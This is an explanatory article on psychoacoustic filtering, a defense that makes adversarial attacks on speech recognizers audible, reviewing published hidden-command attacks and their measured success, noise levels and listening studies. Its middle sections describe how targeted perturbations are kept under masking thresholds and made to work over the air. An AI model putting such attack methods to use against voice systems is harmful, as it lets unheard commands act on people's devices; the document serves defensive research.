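# Psychoacoustic filtering: making attacks on speech recognition audible

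## How can a speech recognizer respond to sounds that people cannot hear?

Psychoacoustic filtering defends speech recognizers (ASR), which turn recorded speech into text, against altered recordings. Since 2018, researchers have developed attacks in which someone alters a recording so that the recognizer transcribes a sentence the attacker chose, while people who play it notice little or nothing. The filter uses psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, to remove the sounds a listener could not perceive before the recognizer processes the recording. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a working version in *DOMPTEUR*.

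Such attacks are possible because recognizers and ears use different parts of a sound. People do not hear faint components that are close to loud ones. A recognizer receives the sound as a grid of numbers that includes these faint components along with the rest.

### Levels, frames and bins

Decibels (dB) express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of two powers P₁ and P₂ in decibels is 10·log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so ten times the power is 10 dB more, a hundred times is 20 dB more, and twice is about 3 dB more. For sound in air, engineers set 0 dB at a fixed pressure near that of the quietest sound people can hear. Painter and Spanias's *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* puts the threshold of pain at roughly 140 dB on that scale.

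A spectrogram shows how a sound's energy is distributed across frequencies and how that changes over time. To compute one, a program cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames and applies a Fourier transform to each, which splits the frame into its frequencies. Each cell of the resulting grid, called a time-frequency bin, gives the energy in a narrow frequency range during one frame. Recordings for speech recognition typically have 16,000 samples per second, enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. At that rate, a frame of 512 samples lasts 32 milliseconds and its bins are 31.25 Hz apart.

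### From sound to words

Eisenhofer and colleagues built their filter into Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit from Johns Hopkins University. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it also ran Kaldi (*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, 2018). Kaldi is a hybrid system that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of word sequences. It works in three stages.

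The program first extracts features by computing a spectrogram and taking the logarithm of the magnitude in every bin. The acoustic network then estimates the probability of each speech sound (a phone, or a finer unit that depends on the neighbouring phones) in each frame. Finally, a decoder searches for the most probable sequence of words, given those estimates, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of which words tend to follow which.

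The logarithm makes faint bins easy to change. If energies add, one unit of energy raises a bin holding one unit by 3 dB, but a bin holding a thousand units by only 0.004 dB. An attacker can therefore change the features a good deal by adding very little sound where the recording is quiet. Ordinary training does not discourage the network from relying on such bins. Eisenhofer and colleagues later found that a standard Kaldi model transcribed less accurately after they removed the inaudible parts of its input. This suggests that the model relies on those parts, although some of the loss may come from giving it input unlike its training data.

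### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. For speech, write x for the original recording and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered recording and the original. The attacker looks for a δ such that

$$x' = x + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ASR}(x') = y',$$

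where y′ is a sentence the attacker picked in advance. That makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack only has to produce some error, which is much easier and usually less useful. In a white-box attack the attacker also knows everything about the model, including its internal weights.

White-box attackers adapt the procedure used to train neural networks. In training, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, works out how each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording in small steps until the recognizer outputs the target sentence.

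Researchers measure the result with the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference text. For example, Eisenhofer and colleagues used the target "send secret financial report". If the recognizer returns "send a secret financial", it has inserted one word and deleted one, so the WER is 2/4, or 50%. If the attack fails and the recognizer returns the ten words that the speaker said, none of which occur in the target, there are four substitutions and six insertions, so the WER is 250%. Values above 100% are therefore normal for failed attacks. A low WER usually means that the recognizer accurately transcribed what the speaker said, but for an attack the reference is the attacker's target, so a low WER means that the attack succeeded.

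How much sound the attacker added is a separate matter. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg) compares the energy of the original with that of the perturbation in each short segment, converts each ratio to decibels and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SNRseg} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{energy of } x \text{ in segment } k}{\text{energy of } \delta \text{ in segment } k}$$

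Eisenhofer and colleagues used segments of 16 milliseconds. Suppose a recording has only two segments, a vowel with energy 1,000 and a pause with energy 0.1, and the perturbation has energy 1 in both. The ratios are 30 dB and −10 dB, so the SNRseg, their average, is 10 dB. A plain signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the recording's total energy by the perturbation's, would be 27 dB and would not show that the perturbation is louder than the recording during the pause. A lower SNRseg means more added noise, and below zero the noise is on average stronger than the signal.

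Energy is a poor guide to what people notice. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, hid the command "open the door" in 100 recordings, first limiting only the perturbation's energy and then adding a penalty for energy that people would hear. Every attack succeeded with both methods. The penalty lowered the plain signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the perturbation became stronger. But it also moved the perturbation to parts of the sound where hearing is weak, and the estimated sound quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. A standard algorithm, not listeners, produced this estimate.

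### What people do not hear

When nothing else sounds, a tone must reach a certain level before an average listener detects it. This hearing threshold in quiet depends on frequency. A common approximation, with f in kilohertz and the result in decibels, is

$$T(f) = 3.64\,f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 0.001\,f^4 .$$

The quietest tone a person can hear in silence is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz (where hearing is most sensitive) and 66 dB at 16,000 Hz. Painter and Spanias note that these values are for a young listener with acute hearing, so many people cannot hear sounds this quiet.

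Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing, and the raised level is called the masking threshold. In frequency masking, a loud sound hides fainter sounds that play at the same time at nearby frequencies. This happens because the inner ear behaves like a bank of overlapping filters, and a strong sound in one filter's range makes a weak one there undetectable. Each range is called a critical band. It is about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and roughly a fifth of the centre frequency above 500 Hz. Psychoacousticians measure the distance between frequencies in these bands and call one band a Bark.

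How well a sound hides others depends on its level and on whether it is noise or a tone. Noise is much better at hiding a tone than a tone is at hiding noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a narrow band of noise at 410 Hz and 80 dB hid a tone at the same frequency up to 76 dB. In another, an 80 dB tone at 1,000 Hz hid noise around that frequency only up to 56 dB, which is 20 dB lower.

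Masking also affects faint sounds that come just before or after a loud one. After the loud sound stops, the ear needs time to recover, and people cannot hear faint sounds for about 50 to 300 milliseconds, depending on how strong and how long the loud sound was. A weaker effect hides faint sounds in the last one or two milliseconds before the loud sound begins.

### How MPEG-1 computes a masking threshold

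Engineers needed this knowledge for audio compression long before attackers did. The MPEG-1 standard, adopted at the end of 1992 and best known for the MP3 format, saves space by storing sound coarsely, which adds noise. An encoder estimates the masking threshold and tries to keep the noise below it. *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression* (Pan, 1995) reports that expert listeners under optimal conditions could not reliably tell originals from versions compressed six to one. The standard includes two example models of hearing. The simpler one, model 1, works roughly as follows.

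The program computes the spectrum of a frame and converts it to assumed sound levels, because a digital file does not specify how loudly it will be played. Baldussi (1995), in *Digital Audio*, reproduces the text of model 1 from the later MPEG-2 standard, which sets the maximum at 96 dB. The program then identifies maskers, treating sharp peaks in the spectrum as tones and combining the remaining energy in each critical band into one noise-like masker. It discards maskers below the threshold in quiet, and also tones within half a Bark of a stronger tone.

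Each remaining masker then also affects neighbouring frequencies. The effect falls off steeply towards lower frequencies and more gently towards higher ones, and the louder the masker, the gentler the upper slope. Finally, the program converts the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet from decibels to powers, adds them, and converts the sum back to decibels. Two contributions of 50 dB, for instance, make 53 dB. Where no masker is near, only the threshold in quiet remains. The model, as O'Reilly's *Example Codec Perceptual Model* describes it, estimates simultaneous masking frame by frame, not temporal masking.

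The masking threshold around a single tone can be calculated with the formulas in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a simplified variant of model 1 and treats every masker as a tone, the weaker kind, to avoid overestimating masking. For a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB, the threshold at the tone's own frequency is 8.4 dB below it, at 71.6 dB. From there, the threshold falls by 12.2 dB to 59.4 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, and by 27 dB to 44.6 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. The threshold in quiet is about 3 dB in this region and doesn't noticeably change these values. A 50 dB component would thus count as inaudible at 1,170 Hz but audible at 850 Hz.

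These numbers are estimates. In the experiment with the 1,000 Hz tone, noise became audible at 56 dB, well under the 71.6 dB that the formula allows at the tone's own frequency. The comparison is loose, since the experiment used a band of noise and the formula concerns single bins, but it suggests that sounds below the computed threshold may still be audible. The estimates also assume a particular playback level, and turning up the volume can raise quiet sounds above the threshold in quiet.

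### Hiding a sentence near the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 model in an attack called psychoacoustic hiding, which keeps the perturbation near or below the masking threshold of the original recording. They assumed a white-box attacker who feeds the altered file straight into Kaldi, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. They trained Kaldi on more than 80 hours of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*.

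Many different sequences of speech sounds lead the decoder to the same words, just as people can speak a sentence quickly or slowly. The attack first uses an alignment routine in Kaldi to find the sequence that best fits the given recording, which determines what the acoustic network should output in every frame. It then adjusts the recording step by step. Schönherr and colleagues rebuilt the feature extraction as extra layers of the network, so that the computation runs back to the raw waveform.

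The masking threshold acts as a brake on these adjustments. The program computes it once, from the original recording, and stores it. During each iteration it calculates for every bin how much room is left:

$$\text{room} = \text{threshold} - \text{level of the perturbation} + \lambda$$

The allowance λ is how far, in decibels, the perturbation may exceed the threshold. The room left in each bin is λ minus the amount by which the perturbation already exceeds the threshold. The program sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the planned change in each bin by the result, so bins with no room stop changing. A second, fixed factor gives more weight to bins where the threshold is high. For example, if the perturbation in a bin is already 5 dB over the threshold, the bin is frozen when λ = 0 dB but has 15 dB of room when λ = 20 dB.

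Whether the attack worked depended largely on λ. Schönherr and colleagues tried to plant the same target text in 72 spoken recordings, with 500 iterations each. The excess in the last column is their own measure of audible noise. They added up the decibels by which the perturbation exceeded the threshold and divided the sum by the total number of bins.

| Allowance λ | Mean WER towards the target | Mean excess over the threshold |
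|---|---|---|
| no threshold used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

The team regarded 20 dB as a good compromise, though it permits a hundred times the power that the model counts as inaudible. Even at λ = 0 dB, the perturbation did not stay under the threshold everywhere, partly because a change in one bin spills over into its neighbours. "Inaudible" is therefore only a loose description of these attacks, and the team also ran listening tests to measure how much people noticed.

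The strict settings worked better than the averages suggest. In a further experiment, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and target sentences at random, left out pairs that would have needed more than six phones per second, and ran the attack for up to 5,000 iterations, stopping as soon as the transcription matched the target exactly. Out of 100 attempts per setting, the failures ranged from two (speech, λ = 40 dB) to nine (music, λ = 0 dB). Even with no allowance, most attacks eventually succeeded, though they could need 500 or 1,000 iterations, and every iteration can add noise. Among successful examples, the plain signal-to-noise ratio was better at λ = 20 dB (21.76 dB) than at λ = 0 dB (19.38 dB), and the researchers advised attackers to raise the allowance before raising the number of iterations.

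Timing mattered nearly as much. When the program spread the target evenly over the recording, the mean word error rate at λ = 20 dB was 64.29%. The alignment routine lowered it to 36.43% and also reduced the excess noise. The attack worked best at around four phones per second, so a short clip can hold only a short command. Computing an example for ten seconds of audio took less than two minutes on a six-core desktop processor.

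Qin and colleagues also succeeded against Lingvo, an end-to-end recognizer in which a single network turns audio into text without a separate statistical decoder. This suggests that the earlier results did not depend on a quirk of Kaldi's hybrid design. Their attack has two stages. The first searches for any small perturbation that yields the target sentence. The second lets the perturbation grow in overall size but penalizes every decibel by which it exceeds the masking threshold. The program increases the weight of that penalty while the attack works and reduces it when the attack fails. All 1,000 examples produced exactly the intended sentence, on a model that transcribed the unaltered recordings with a WER of 4.47%. The targets were full sentences of about the same length as the originals.

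None of those examples worked, however, when Qin and colleagues added simulated room echo. Versions tuned to survive the echo succeeded about half the time, but their perturbations were easier to hear. Research on playback through real loudspeakers soon followed. *Imperio* (2019) models the room as another mathematical operation on the signal and includes it when computing the attack. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) reported that attacks that had once needed a direct data connection now also worked over the air.

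Schönherr and colleagues tried to counter their own attack by passing the altered recordings through MP3 compression, which discards much of what people cannot hear. This garbled the hidden command but did not restore the original transcription, because the network had not been trained on compressed audio. They expected that a recognizer trained on such audio would still have weaknesses, but that attackers could exploit them only with audible changes.

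## Why try to make attacks audible instead of preventing them?

Thorsten Eisenhofer, then a doctoral student in Bochum, tested that expectation in 2019. He placed an MP3 encoder in front of Kaldi and also trained Kaldi on MP3 files. That October, Ruhr-Universität Bochum reported that Kaldi no longer recognized the secret messages unless the attacker moved them into the range of human hearing, where people could distinctly hear the static that carried them. Kaldi still recognized ordinary speech as well as before, but only after the retraining. The university's article gives no error rates or noise levels, so it is only evidence of a promising first trial.

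Eisenhofer wanted listeners to hear that something was wrong with a manipulated audio file, and did not expect to stop people from manipulating files. In the best case, he said, an attacker would have to change the file so much that it sounded more like the hidden message than the original. Two years later, in *DOMPTEUR*, he and his colleagues made this argument explicit and replaced the encoder with their own filter.

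### The argument for a weaker goal

Eisenhofer and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything the recognizer receives. Such an attacker can get the transcription "unlock the front door" without perturbing the original recording, by replacing it with one of someone saying those words. A recognizer that blocked this would also block the owner, so no recognizer that accepts spoken commands can stop every attack.

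This is hard to dispute, but the weakness is in the device, which obeys any voice. A recognizer that correctly transcribes a spoken command has made no mistake, and even a perfect recognizer would not fix the device. It also doesn't follow that hidden commands are unavoidable, since a recognizer could in principle accept every plainly spoken command and reject every disguised one. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, mainly by pointing to the record of earlier defenses.

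Proposed defenses against adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown, in three papers, to be weaker than first reported. Defenses often worked until someone designed an attack with the defense in mind. Eisenhofer and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers have broken all the proposed defenses, but in their survey of the literature they write "most", and they draw largely on work with image classifiers. One speech defense they name compared the transcription of a whole recording with transcriptions of its parts. Its tests against adaptive attackers later proved insufficient. They doubt another, which compares the output of several recognizers, because a similar assumption had failed for images. They also cite a theoretical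 result by Shamir and colleagues that, under certain conditions, one can always expect to find adversarial examples. The premise that prevention is unlikely to work is reasonable, but for speech it was largely an extrapolation.

The remaining premise is that an attack is much less useful once people can hear it. Eisenhofer and colleagues assert this without much argument. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues had already explained in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) that a device owner who overhears an unwanted command may recognize it as unwanted and cancel it. The practical value of the defense depends on how often owners do this.

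The argument leads to an unusual threat model (a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can do). It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the system's internals and, in this case, also its training data. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping a system's design secret. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that secrecy would not protect the system for long anyway, because attackers can query it, build an approximate copy from its answers and compute the attack on the copy.

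Attacks computed on one speech recognizer vary widely in how well they work on another. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed attacks on Kaldi and tried them on two products of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time in both products, while "airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time in one and never in the other. The attacks they tried on DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer, all failed. Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the recognizer is therefore generous to the attacker, which is appropriate for a stress test.

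The attack is also targeted, and the attacker may change the recording as much as they like. Most earlier evaluations capped the size of the perturbation and counted how often the attack succeeded. Without a cap, the defense fails only if an attack succeeds and listeners don't notice it, so researchers have to measure the added noise and ask people what they hear.

### Hearing, suspecting and understanding

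"Noticing" an attack can mean hearing the added sound, suspecting from it that someone is tampering with the recording or the device, or understanding the hidden command. A person may hear the sound without suspecting tampering. For example, someone who hears a hiss over a song on the radio will usually blame the reception.

The filter is meant only to make attacks audible. The attacker has to use components that people can hear, but the filter does not restrict what those components sound like. Eisenhofer and colleagues motivate their design with research on image classifiers, which use any pattern that helps predict the label, including ones that people do not recognize. Speech recognizers may do the same with audible patterns. A network could respond to a screech as if it were a vowel, and a loud screech would pass the filter.

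Carlini and colleagues showed that people can hear a command without understanding it. They computed commands for CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recognizer, without starting from a recording. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but Sphinx can recognize one from far fewer, so they aimed for four. Their program then searched for a waveform with the right features, repeatedly playing its attempts through a loudspeaker and correcting for the distortion. One command took 32 hours to compute, and Sphinx recognized it 82 of the 100 times it was played.

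People did much worse. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe such commands. The workers could replay each clip as often as they liked and earned a bonus for correct answers. Only one of 377 transcriptions captured the command's meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech. In a second test, the researchers put an artificial command between two sentences spoken by a person. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, which suggests that most did not recognize it as speech. But transcription is a demanding test, and people may understand more than they can write down.

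These commands were clearly audible. In a related black-box experiment on Google's recognizer, the researchers played garbled commands that reached the phones at about 88 dB, over background noise of 73 dB. The phones accepted a garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials. Online listeners understood it 22% of the time, compared with 89% for the normal version. But the method was unreliable. Listeners understood the garbled "Call 911" 94% of the time, although the researchers had thought it unintelligible.

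A listener who becomes suspicious must still act in time to prevent harm. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point about devices that beep, buzz or flash whenever they accept a command. Such alerts help only if someone is present and can still undo the action. An owner can switch airplane mode back off, but can't undo a visit to a web page that has already installed malware. An audible attack is the same kind of alert but vaguer, because the owner hasn't been told what a burst of static means.

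### When nobody is listening

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker must alter a given input so slightly that no one can tell the two versions apart. A less restricted attacker needs only an input that seems genuine enough not to arouse suspicion, and an unrestricted attacker may submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would be limited to such imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example.

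One of their examples is a voice assistant. Hiding a command helps an attacker only if someone is there to hear it and the assistant carries it out without confirming it aloud, since a spoken confirmation would reveal the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind the confirmation, perhaps because the house is empty, has little reason to hide the command and can play the plain words. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about stop signs. An attacker could compute a subtle alteration that makes a self-driving car miss a sign, but knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

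This reasoning has gaps. A brief chime is easier to miss than a spoken sentence, and some attackers need secrecy only until the command takes effect. A burglar, for example, may not care what the assistant announces once the door is open. The objection is still serious for psychoacoustic filtering, because it implies that few attackers need the attacks the filter rules out.

Software also transcribes recordings that nobody plays. Eisenhofer and colleagues fed their test attacks into the recognizer as files, not through a loudspeaker, because this favors the attacker, whose signal arrives undistorted. But no one hears a real attack that arrives as a file unless someone plays it, so audibility is least likely to help when the attack is strongest.

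An audible attack at least leaves evidence. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, consider a bank that identifies customers by voice. If a customer reports suspicious activity, staff who replay the recording would notice a song where they expected speech. That could help the bank trace the attack or prevent another, but only after the first loss.

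### Audible sounds with an innocent explanation

An attacker can give listeners a harmless explanation for what they hear. Yuan and colleagues, for example, hid commands in songs. For playback through loudspeakers, they needed strong perturbations with roughly 70% of the music's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.3 to 1.7 dB). They played the songs 1.5 metres from a phone and passed its recordings to Kaldi. With the best of three loudspeakers, Kaldi recognized the two test commands 90% and 96% of the time.

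The researchers then surveyed 204 people on Mechanical Turk. On average, 65.2% heard something abnormal in the songs made for loudspeakers. But 40% thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or resembled a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song. Fewer than 1% believed they heard words other than the lyrics, and nobody identified a word of the command.

The survey deserves some caution because many participants can't have heard every clip in full. Each had to rate 26 clips of about 20 seconds, which would take almost nine minutes to play, but the whole survey lasted five to six minutes. Travers and colleagues also cite a survey in which more than 90% of listeners noticed speech in attacks from *CommanderSong*, which is hard to reconcile with the original result.

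Travers and colleagues argue that attackers only need to make a sound plausible and should not aim to make it inaudible. A sound is plausible if trained listeners would accept it as coming from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line. They call an attack "surreptitious" if it is plausible to people and also evades automatic checks on the signal. They tested the idea on speaker identification, which determines who is speaking, and not on transcription.

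The listening study used answers from 119 people who had passed quality checks. Participants first heard six clips with the expected ratings, then rated 30 more as normal, abnormal or unsure. With small perturbations, they rated the surreptitious attack normal almost as often as clean genuine recordings, within five percentage points. With perturbations a hundred times larger, they rated the same type of attack abnormal 61.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for randomly chosen genuine recordings. When a later version of the *CommanderSong* method was used to hide a command in a song, they rated the clips abnormal 93.7% of the time. A song is unusual input for a system that expects a customer's voice, but it would be normal in a living room.

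So heavy tampering does make an attack easier to notice, at least when listeners know what to listen for. But the same listeners rated noisy genuine recordings as abnormal 46.2% of the time, so anyone who treated every abnormal sound as an attack would raise a false alarm for nearly half of those recordings. This matters for a defense that relies on people reacting to noise, because owners who often hear static and find nothing wrong will probably start to ignore it.

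Attackers also have alternatives to static. In *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues built an attack that works like a constantly changing equalizer. It splits speech into short frames and turns 128 frequency bands up or down in each. They designed it to make a speaker verification system, which checks a claimed identity, accept the recording as someone else's voice. For comparison, they adapted the masking attack by Qin and colleagues to the same task.

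The equalizer attack changed the waveform more than three times as much as the masking attack, which was designed around the masking threshold. Yet when listeners had to choose which of the two sounded more like the original, they picked the equalizer version 65.9% of the time. Part of the reason may be that both attacks had to work when played in a room, and that requirement makes added noise harder to hide. In a real room, the equalizer attack succeeded in all 40 tests at one metre and the masking attack in 37. At 3.5 metres, both succeeded 90% of the time.

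Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, from Aachen and Leiden, restricted the equalizer further in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper. They kept one setting for the whole clip, which changes the sound roughly as a different microphone or room would. Their program multiplies each frequency band of the spectrogram by a constant between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and adjusts these constants until the classifier makes a mistake. With ε = 0.2, it can reduce one band to 80% of its value and raise another to 120%. It has only 64 or 128 constants to adjust, depending on the model, but small values of ε still considerably lowered accuracy in recognizing everyday sounds, musical instruments and 35 spoken keywords. Training on such examples made the models more robust but took up to ten times as long. The researchers believe their changes sound more natural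 than added noise and call for a listening study to test this.

Equalizer attacks are a particular concern for psychoacoustic filtering because they can work by changing components that people hear clearly, which the filter leaves in place. But neither team attacked a recognizer that used such a filter, and neither tried to produce a chosen sentence. Dettmer and colleagues needed only a wrong label. Making a recognizer output a whole command may be much harder, especially with a single equalizer setting for the entire clip.

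### What audibility can still achieve

These objections narrow the case for the filter, but it still makes covert attacks on a device harder when people are near it. The attacker now needs a recording and a setting in which the extra sound has an innocent explanation. The filter also takes away some of the benefit of being hard to notice. Gilmer and colleagues grant that this benefit exists, since attackers can deny a less noticeable attack more credibly and may be able to use it for longer before someone detects it.

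Whether making attacks audible is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the filter loses on ordinary speech. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a car should recognize ordinary stop signs less accurately to resist small, imperceptible changes to them. Designers of speech recognizers face the same choice, because the filter affects every recording and most users will probably never encounter an attack.

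Eisenhofer and colleagues regard audibility as a first step. Their further aim is to make attackers change a recording so much that listeners hear the target sentence in it. Listeners would then no longer have to guess what a burst of static meant.

Two observations by Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be possible. When they started from silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the command. When they made their attacks robust to louder noise, the altered songs became measurably more similar to a recording of the spoken command. The perturbation did not work without the song, so they concluded that the song normally supplies some of the speech sounds the recognizer needs.

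In the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, however, Sphinx accepted audible sounds that most listeners did not even try to transcribe. Removing inaudible components would not prevent such attacks. The recognizer would also have to stop responding to audible patterns that mean nothing to people, and Eisenhofer and colleagues leave how to achieve this to future work. Even with such a recognizer, an attacker could still play the plain command when nobody was there to hear it.

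## How does the filter decide what to remove?

DOMPTEUR applies two filters to a recording before Kaldi's acoustic network processes it. The psychoacoustic filter sets to zero the time-frequency bins that a model of hearing classifies as inaudible and, if the user chooses, some that it classifies as audible. The band-pass filter removes frequencies outside a fixed range. Eisenhofer and colleagues also train the recognizer from scratch on speech filtered this way.

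### From spectrogram to mask

The program first computes a short-time Fourier transform of the recording, as is done to make a spectrogram, which gives a level S(n,k) for each frame n and frequency bin k. It then uses the hearing model from the MPEG-1 standard to calculate a masking threshold H(n,k) for each bin in each frame of the same recording. The thresholds are much higher during a loud vowel than in a pause.

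The filter then builds a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry per bin:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Φ is the margin, in decibels. Finally, the program multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, bin by bin:

$$T = S \odot M$$

The comparison must be in decibels because Φ is in decibels. The mask, however, multiplies the spectrogram's own values, so a zero in the mask removes all the energy in that bin. The filter therefore removes a bin that is 1 dB under the limit but passes one that is 1 dB over it at full strength, along with any perturbation it contains.

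This cuts off the cheapest route for an attacker, which is to change the faintest bins. If a perturbation raises a bin from 5 to 15 dB and both levels lie under the limit, the network receives the same value in either case. (Kaldi's features are logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a working program has to substitute some small fixed value.)

The filter computes the thresholds from the audio it receives, without access to the original recording, so an attacker's perturbation helps to determine them. The attack program that Eisenhofer and colleagues published accounts for this by recalculating the thresholds at regular intervals as it changes the recording.

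In the code, the programs for training, transcribing and attacking all take the margin Φ and the two cut-off frequencies as settings, so the filter stays in place when the recognizer is in use. The documentation calls Φ a "scaling factor", although the formula adds it to the threshold. Both descriptions are correct, because adding 12 dB to a threshold multiplies the corresponding power by about 16. In the earlier attack paper by Schönherr and colleagues, Φ instead means the distance between the perturbation and the threshold.

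### An example with six bins

The following levels and thresholds are invented. They describe six bins from one frame of a vowel, all in decibels.

| Frequency | Level S | Threshold H | S − H | Mask at Φ = 0 | Mask at Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 78 | 60 | +18 | 1 | 1 |
| 700 Hz | 50 | 57 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 Hz | 62 | 48 | +14 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,500 Hz | 47 | 39 | +8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,000 Hz | 20 | 24 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
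| 7,500 Hz | 35 | 15 | +20 | 1 | 1 |

At Φ = 0 the filter removes two bins. The one at 700 Hz has more energy than the bin at 2,500 Hz, but the strong component at 500 Hz masks it. At Φ = 12 the filter also removes the bin at 2,500 Hz, even though it is 8 dB above its threshold and therefore audible according to the model. Both masks keep the bin at 7,500 Hz, but the band-pass filter then removes it because it lies above 7,000 Hz.

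Suppose an attacker wants to use the bin at 700 Hz. Raising it from 50 to 55 dB achieves nothing, because its threshold is 57 dB. The attacker has to exceed 57 dB at Φ = 0 and 69 dB at Φ = 12. Exceeding 69 dB would make this bin louder than any other in the table except the one at 500 Hz. In practice the limit would also change, because adding that much energy would raise the thresholds around the bin.

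### What the margin does

With Φ = 0, the filter removes exactly what the hearing model classifies as inaudible. An attacker can then work just above the threshold, where the model predicts that a listener could barely hear the change. A positive margin forces the attacker to use louder components, but it also removes sounds that people can hear. A negative margin keeps some of the inaudible sound. At Φ = −6, the filter keeps a bin if it has more than a quarter of the power it would need to be audible. This may help recognition, but it also lets attackers hide some of their changes in inaudible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested negative margins only on ordinary speech. They tested attacks at margins from 0 to 14 dB, and recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker with full knowledge.

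Hearing researchers had built similar filters long before, for a different purpose. Balazs, Laback and colleagues (2010), in *Time–Frequency Sparsity by Removing Perceptually Irrelevant Components*, wanted to describe sounds with fewer numbers without any audible loss. They also estimated a masking threshold, shifted it by some decibels and removed everything below it. To choose the shift, they tested 36 people with normal hearing and looked for the largest shift at which these listeners could not tell the filtered sound from the original. On average, 32% of the components fell below the resulting limit. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead varied their margin and measured how this affected recognition and attacks.

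A large margin removes parts of the signal that listeners can easily hear. In *The Perception of Audio Signals Reduced by Overmasking*, Deutsch, Noll and Eckel (1992) raised the masking function above its normal level. The normal function left about 70% of the spectral components. When they kept only 40% or 5%, listeners clearly heard the difference, speech became harder to understand, and music was reduced to its leading voice. In DOMPTEUR, only the recognizer receives such a reduced version. People in the room still hear the full recording, so with a large margin the recognizer has less information than they do.

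The thresholds in DOMPTEUR probably lie lower, relative to the signal, than the formulas of Qin and colleagues would put them, so Φ = 12 can't be read as "12 dB above the limit of human hearing". By those formulas, a 1,000 Hz tone of any loudness raises the threshold at its own frequency to only 8.4 dB below the tone. If DOMPTEUR used exactly these thresholds, a margin of 12 dB would delete the tone, along with strong isolated peaks in speech. Yet recognizers with margins of 12 and 14 dB still transcribed most words correctly.

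The description of the filter does not give the reference level for its decibels. In their attack, Schönherr and colleagues scaled every recording so that its loudest bin lay at 95 dB. Three of them also worked on DOMPTEUR, which may well do the same. A filter with this scaling would treat a whispered sentence and a shouted one alike. One very loud click in a recording would lower the levels assigned to all the speech in it, putting more of that speech below the threshold in quiet. Margins can be compared between experiments that use the same code, but a 12 dB margin in another implementation could remove much more or much less.

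### Why the speech band is wider than the voice

Eisenhofer and colleagues put the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, while the recordings extend to 8,000 Hz. They argue that frequencies outside speech give an attacker room while contributing little to recognition. Their band-pass filter discards such frequencies after feature extraction, just before the acoustic network. It uses the same cut-offs for every frame of every recording. (The printed formula swaps the labels of the two cut-offs and, taken literally, would delete the speech band itself. The text makes the intention clear.)

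The band-pass filter removes some audible sound because speech doesn't need it. At 7,500 Hz, for example, the approximation for the threshold in quiet gives about 4 dB, so a young listener in a silent room would notice even a very faint tone. With the filter in place, an attacker can't use a faint high whistle that people might hear but wouldn't connect with speech.

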